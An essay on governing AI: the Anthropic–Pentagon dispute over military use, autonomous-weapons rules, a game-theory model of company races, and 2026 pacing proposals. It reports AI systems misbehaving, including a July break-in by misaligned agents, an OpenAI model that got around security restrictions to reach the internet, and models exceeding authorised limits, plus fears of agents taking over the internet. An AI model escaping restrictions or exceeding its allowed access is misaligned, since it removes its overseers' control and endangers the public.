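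EFF proposes a simple remedy: never give computers the power to launch devastating weapons, and make sure AI can't fake orders from someone who has that power. EFF argues that people could choose not to cause an AI apocalypse, because they train these systems and decide what to connect them to. The rule is a good one for launch authority and would have few drawbacks, but it doesn't cover advice from AI. A leader with ten minutes to decide and a confident recommendation on the screen is in much the same position as the officer with 36 seconds. A deadline gives people less time to question a model in a crisis, and Payne found that some models also become more aggressive under deadlines. His games can't show how these two effects would combine, because no person made the final choice.

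### Companies that tried to set limits

If the danger depends on how armies use AI, the companies that supply it could refuse some uses. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software that analysed drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed that promise from its AI principles in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies sharing their values should help to support national security. The new principles commit Google to human oversight and respect for international law.

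Anthropic lost the Pentagon as a customer after keeping its limits on how the military could use Claude. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), and the military was using Claude on classified networks, including in operations against Iran. The Pentagon wanted freedom to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, considered the technology too unreliable for such weapons and wanted humans to make the final decision to use force.

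The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation lets the Pentagon bar the company's products from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled for the company under one of the laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court considered the designation unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI policy.

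On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported. The Pentagon had argued that soldiers might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence behind this fear. Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had claimed that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority considered the fear reasonable and did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant harm, which the dissenting judge would have required.

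In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider its September ruling, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The ruling stands unless the court changes it.

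Both sides were arguing about control, but they meant control by different people. Safety researchers often want a model to refuse harmful orders, so they can see a refusal as a sign that a safeguard works. To a commander in the middle of an operation, a model that refuses a lawful order is out of control. The White House took the commander's side in June. Its memorandum requires the national security agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the armed forces depend on. The agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate this policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that observers largely see this clause as a response to the dispute with Anthropic.

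The best argument for the government is the democratic one that voters can remove a president but not the board of an AI company. Few people would want executives to be able to disable a weapon during a war because they disapproved of it. This is a strong reason to stop suppliers from interfering with systems they have already sold, but a much weaker reason to punish a company for stating in advance which uses it won't agree to. The appeals court treated the two issues as connected because Anthropic trains Claude and could in theory send the Pentagon an altered version.

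Seventeen former senior national security officials, who served under presidents of both parties, also asked the court to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they pointed out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before he formally made it, which suggested to them that he had found the reasons afterwards. They warned that companies would have less reason to build safeguards if the Pentagon could penalise any it disliked.

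The democratic argument also requires voters to know what they are voting on. American voters could not read the targeting doctrine their government adopted in April, and the memorandum leaves accountability for military AI with commanders and agency heads. Congress could pass its own limits on autonomous weapons, which would have the democratic authority that Anthropic's contract terms lacked.

### Rules for autonomous weapons

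An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Many military drones don't qualify, because a remote operator chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI at all. Autonomous weapons raise legal questions because the person who activates one may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

International humanitarian law already applies to military AI. It obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. These judgements depend on the circumstances at the time of the attack. For example, a commander might send a weapon to destroy a particular kind of military truck, expecting it to find one on an empty road. If it finds one three hours later beside a crowded market, the commander's judgement was sound when he made it, but nobody has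 judged whether to attack in the new circumstances.

American policy allows autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09 requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners want the stricter standard of meaningful human control, partly because the military decides what level is appropriate. The June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and requires it to review the policy every year after that.

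On 30 September Hegseth ordered officials to plan a new military command for autonomous warfare by 1 October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that the command is still a concept and that some of its intended powers may need legislation. A Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command. The US Army's own timetable includes speeding up the delivery of autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous weapons such as artillery and missiles by the 2028 fiscal year.

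International talks on autonomous weapons are moving more slowly. Countries have discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that also covers mines and blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. On 21 November, the convention's members instead gave a group of government experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and insisted that a treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

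About 100 countries supported binding rules, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reported, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention has 128 members and works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. The experts have until late 2028 to finish. The American fiscal year 2028 ends that September, so the US Army could have autonomous weapons in the field before the experts decide what to recommend.

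The White House defends this pace partly by pointing to rivals, which it accuses of using military AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". If that is true, a country that gives up autonomous weapons alone may only leave them to less careful armies. That risk is also a reason to want a treaty that binds the rivals. Kritski and Almeida cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as proof that governments can agree to ban a dangerous technology.

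Compliance with a treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to check. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person's approval for each strike can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Requiring records would be more useful than regulating the weapon itself. For example, a treaty could require governments to log who approved each strike and how long they took, and to show the log to investigators afterwards.

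## Can developers choose a direction while they compete, and should the choice be theirs?

A country that gives up autonomous weapons on its own may leave them to less careful armies, and AI companies have a similar worry about their competitors. A developer that tests for longer, or sells only narrow tools, may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, and the hastier company then decides what kind of AI everyone else gets. If that is right, no single developer is free to choose a direction, and there is little point in blaming a company for the direction it takes.

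### A race between two companies

Suppose two companies must each choose whether to be careful or to rush. Being careful might mean more months of testing, or building agents that ask before they spend money. If both are careful, each earns 3. If only one rushes, it earns 4 and the careful one earns 1. If both rush, each earns 2.

Each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does. It earns 4 instead of 3 if its rival is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if its rival rushes. So both companies rush and earn 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would earn if both were careful. Neither can fix this alone, because a company that becomes careful while its rival keeps rushing drops from 2 to 1.

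Now suppose a regulator imposes a fine of 2 on any company that rushes. Rushing then earns 2 against a careful rival and nothing against a hasty one, so being careful earns more in both cases. But without the fine, rushing earns 1 more than being careful in either case, so a fine of 2 deters rushing only if the regulator catches more than half of those who rush.

Real companies also have reasons to be careful that this example leaves out. One is the fear of a disaster that would hurt all of them, such as an accident that led governments to shut down the industry. Suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% whether one company rushes or both do. Each company would lose 20 in a disaster, so its expected loss is 2.

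| What company A earns | Both careful | Only B rushes | Only A rushes | Both rush |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple race | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| With a fine of 2 for rushing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| With a shared disaster | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

In the last row, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B is careful, A does better to be careful too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B rushes, the danger exists anyway, so A does better to rush, getting 0 instead of −1. A should therefore be careful if it thinks B is more likely than not to be careful. Two companies that trust each other will be careful without any fine, while two that don't will both rush, even though both fear the danger. Letting each company see what the other is doing could change the result even if nobody could punish them.

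This works only if both companies take the danger seriously. If A thinks the chance of a disaster is 3%, its expected loss falls to 0.6 and rushing is again its better choice, whatever B does. Many people in the industry have such doubts. LeCun wrote in November that catastrophic scenarios are ridiculous to anyone who understands how the real world works, according to iProUP's *El jefe de IA de Meta advierte que la humanidad podría perder* (2026).

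Rivals also compete over many rounds. A company that rushes gains 1 now, but loses 1 in every later round if its rival responds by rushing from then on. This is a good reason for restraint if the companies expect to compete for decades, but a weak one if they believe that the first to reach some milestone will win for good. The milestone that AI companies discuss most is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

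### Have regulators solved this before?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor call arms races "an old problem". Companies in American clothing manufacturing, meatpacking, steamboat travel, mining and early aviation once competed by cutting corners on safety, which they could do because the harm fell on other people. A steamboat passenger, for example, could not inspect the boiler before buying a ticket. Regulators can end such races by making companies pay for poor safety, as the fine does in the example, through inspections, liability for accidents, or labels that tell customers what they are buying.

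Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies with poorly controlled AI to do worse in the market. Their evidence is the self-driving car industry, where the safer companies did better. Waymo, which expanded cautiously, has the best safety record. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and the company had to sell it. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo and less safe. Tesla was also aggressive, and when Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025, it was too early to know how much this would hurt the company.

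Narayanan and Kapoor believe that attention to safety caused the success, but four companies are a small sample, and Waymo could also be patient because it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Cruise fell behind largely because regulators revoked its licence, so the example is better evidence that regulation works than that markets work by themselves. The history of transport also suggests that safety standards can come late. They note that transport has had over a century to develop such standards, and that in the early decades of the car nobody considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility.

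They also worried less about companies racing to develop AI than about companies racing to deploy it, but they reconsidered that emphasis after the July break-in.

### What the companies did, from February to September

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes the safeguards it requires for more capable models. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but under the new policy it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The careful company in the example would make the same choice if it expected its rival to rush.

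Yet in the same months, Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June despite the competition. Amodei later estimated that the delay had lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, employees of AI developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the government for help with slowing down. This suggests that many people at these companies did not trust their employers to slow down on their own.

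OpenAI paused some of its training in August and moved resources to safety, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The pause in training models for release lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned training run resumed on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared that month to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but added that AI companies had no formal agreement to do the same. The closest things to one were a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before wide release and a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body that would test models from every company.

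On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive made a more ambitious proposal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies should slow, but not stop, the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the break-in showed what a more capable group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

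Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The access matters because nobody can trust a promise to slow down without a way to check it. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step alone, and OpenAI soon matched it. He wrote that the second step needs government support because some forms of coordination are "legally challenging". Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

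Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, refused to join a coordinated slowdown. According to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026), he argued that AI companies already have strong commercial and legal incentives to make their systems safe, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported his view that each company must ensure its own technology is safe. His position is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about markets, except that they would add regulation. The Muse delay shows that a company can choose to hold back a product, but it is weaker evidence that every company would, and Meta's rivals could not check its reasons.

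President Trump also rejected the idea. Axios quoted him in September as saying that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president, and Russell told NDTV that Trump believes the whole story about AI's risks is a hoax. Amodei's second step therefore lacked the government support it required.

In the week of 21 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released new models on the same day, and SpaceXAI and Xiaomi released others. Hof (2026), in *More agents go rogue*, concluded that there was still no slowdown. But that month OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after one of them got around security restrictions to reach the internet. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI has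 since reported test results for a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so it did not stop developing the line.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that monitoring, bring in an independent external auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for fixing problems. The accord is not a law, and the signatories did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

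None of the four measures limits how fast a company may move or what it may build. The accord states that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). That is closer to Zuckerberg's position than to Amodei's. In the two-company example, the accord would provide some of the checking but no fine. The checking could still help companies that fear a shared disaster, but only if they see one another's audits. Each auditor, however, reports to the company that hired it.

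### What has happened since October

Meta's position has become less clear. On 8 October it told the British Parliament that it had a framework with criteria for slowing, stopping or withholding models. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who runs its AI work, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. According to iProUP, he said that avoiding a loss of control would require the whole industry to depart significantly from its "default path". That view is in tension with Meta's refusal in September, though he proposed no specific restrictions.

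Companies kept releasing models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). METR, which had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, reported that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, mostly because the company was using AI in its own research. If rivals are speeding up in the same way, a careful company that delays by a month falls further behind than it used to.

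On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI both said they wanted limits. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the delay was not a response to an incident. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. The wait does not apply to safety work.

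Anthropic chose a wait of 14 days for itself, but Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every company building the most advanced models. A company that needs 90 days to build each model, and uses each one to help build the next, builds about four a year. A 14-day wait would cut that to 3.5, and a 75-day wait to 2.2, though the real effect would be smaller because an older model could continue the research during the wait. The difference between Anthropic's wait and the one Amodei wants for everyone is a rough measure of how much competition limits the company's choices. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from rivals and investors. Amodei calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

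OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, gave keeping people in control as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. Companies would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold in a series. OpenAI admitted that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It wants shared standards so that careful companies aren't at a disadvantage, as Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* reported. The last row of the table describes this problem, in which a company would be careful if it knew that its rivals were.

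These proposals concern direction as well as speed, because limiting how much AI may do to build its successors, or how far it may exceed people, is a choice about autonomy. The earlier pauses only postponed models of the same kind.

The main doubt is whether outsiders can verify that the companies are doing what they announced. Tech Trenches, a critic's blog, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October, as a risk to investors, before it sold shares to the public. The blogger believes Anthropic did delay something, because a false statement in an investor disclosure carries legal risk. The rise of about 7% in Anthropic's shares on the day of the essay is weak evidence about the delay, because an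 index was adding the stock that day.

Outside evaluators are supposed to resolve this doubt but have only partly done so. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi praises the companies for letting evaluators in but says the evaluators get less access than an employee would, partly because companies want to protect their secrets. The public version of METR's report also lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

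Competition therefore limits developers without dictating everything they do. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave up time and money. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But the delays lasted weeks or a few months, and the companies that delayed want a law to make the others follow. Amodei also claims that good examples spread without a law. When new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick promise to admit evaluators fits this "race to the top", but Meta's refusal to slow down shows its limits. Amodei concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that leading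 also speeds up everyone else.

### Who should choose?

So far the companies have made most of these choices. They know the technology best, but a good decision-maker also needs the right to decide for other people and the power to enforce the decision.

| | Knowledge | Legitimacy | Ability to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Know their own models best, though OpenAI missed what its agents were doing | Answer mainly to owners and customers | Can stop their own work but not a rival's |
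| Governments | Depend heavily on what companies tell them | Strong where voters can remove them and see what they decide | Can bind every company in the country, but not those abroad |
| The public | Knows which risks and benefits it cares about, but little about particular models | The source of a democratic government's authority | Acts through votes, courts, purchases and protests |

Developers' knowledge gives them authority over some questions but not others. An engineer can tell a town how likely a bridge is to collapse, but the town decides whether the bridge is worth the risk. OpenAI can measure how capable its models are, and suggests doing so partly with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 4 means that predicting the next word is, on average, as uncertain as picking from four equally likely words, so a lower figure is better. No one can work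 out from that figure how far AI should surpass people. Altman agrees that society will have to decide this.

Companies also leave most of the danger out of their calculations. In the example, a company that put the chance of a disaster at 3% gained 1 by rushing and expected to lose 0.6. If the rest of the world would also lose 2,000 in the disaster, everyone else's expected loss is 60, but that loss doesn't affect the company's decision. The people who would bear it have a strong claim to take part in the decision, and those who never bought the product can't do so as customers.

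A government can represent them and can impose the fine that the companies cannot impose on each other. Amodei's proposed law would apply only to the companies building the most advanced models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei argues that companies can't do this by themselves because one that breaks the rules could endanger everyone.

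Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the plan has a single point of failure, the regulator. Freedom Bunker reports his complaint that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also warns that companies with many lawyers end up writing the rules aimed at them and shutting out newcomers. A draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, which leaked in October, is some evidence for the second worry. According to Tech Trenches, it would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. Anthropic said it would revise that part, and by the end of November Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed.

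Governments also have interests of their own. The American government punished Anthropic for limiting military uses of its models, and Trump has shown little interest in slowing the industry down. Unlike Amodei, he was elected, so anyone who believes in democracy can't dismiss his refusal just because it is reckless. But legislatures, states and courts have authority too, and voters can change their minds. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington will soon shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Spreading the power to say no among several institutions would also answer part of Le Pogam's objection, because no single regulator could then fail everyone.

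Elected legislatures should decide how much risk is acceptable, independent testers should check whether a model meets that standard, and developers should supply the evidence and pay for it. The public needs enough information to judge whether the legislature chose well. Amodei argues that a slower pace would also leave more time for public debate.

### Proof before release

Russell thinks that slowing down does not address the problem. He told NDTV that Amodei had been driving towards a cliff at 60 miles an hour and now proposed to do 40. Russell wants AI companies to be stopped from going further until they show that their systems have the necessary safety properties, as aircraft manufacturers and drug companies already must. He thinks this is what Amodei is really asking for.

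The main advantage of Russell's rule is that doubt about a model's safety would delay its release. At present a company can release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous. Under the rule, it would first have to show that the model was safe. Every company would face the same requirement, so none would lose its place by waiting.

Engineers know how to test an aircraft, but nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable general AI system will stay under control. A strict version of the rule might therefore amount to a ban on the most powerful systems, an outcome Yampolskiy accepts. A loose version might let companies pass just by filing paperwork. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. Russell's barrier also comes too late for the July break-in, which began during a test, before any release. Amodei's proposal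 covers this better because companies would have to assess the risks when they began to train a model or use it internally.

### Is "no one can stop it" a choice?

People often defend the race by saying that somebody will build superintelligence whatever anyone else does. This may be true for a single company, since in the simple version of the example, a company that stops rushing only hands the market to its rival. But it isn't true for the two companies acting together, or for a government that could fine them both. Anyone who could change the rules but cites the race as a reason not to has made a choice that helps keep the race going.

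The claim that nobody can stop can also be self-fulfilling. If companies fear a shared disaster, each should be careful as long as it expects the others to be. An executive who keeps telling rivals that nobody can stop makes them doubt that others will be careful, which gives them a reason to rush. Wang criticised people who treat superintelligence as inevitable and think the only question is how to build it safely.

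The usual reply is that American rules don't bind China. This limits what any one government can do, since Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. That lead leaves room for delays of weeks or a few months, but a country that stopped for years would lose it. Russell compares the problem to the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, which countries agreed to ban because the damage threatened all of them. Checking compliance with an AI agreement would be harder, and so far the United States and China have agreed only on smaller steps, such as a hotline for reporting incidents.

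Some people who say that AI development can't stop also don't want it to stop. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. thezvi wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it. If he would, competition is the obstacle, and governments could try to remove it. If he wouldn't, Anthropic is building powerful AI because its leaders think that is the right direction, and they should have to defend that choice to the people who will live with it.
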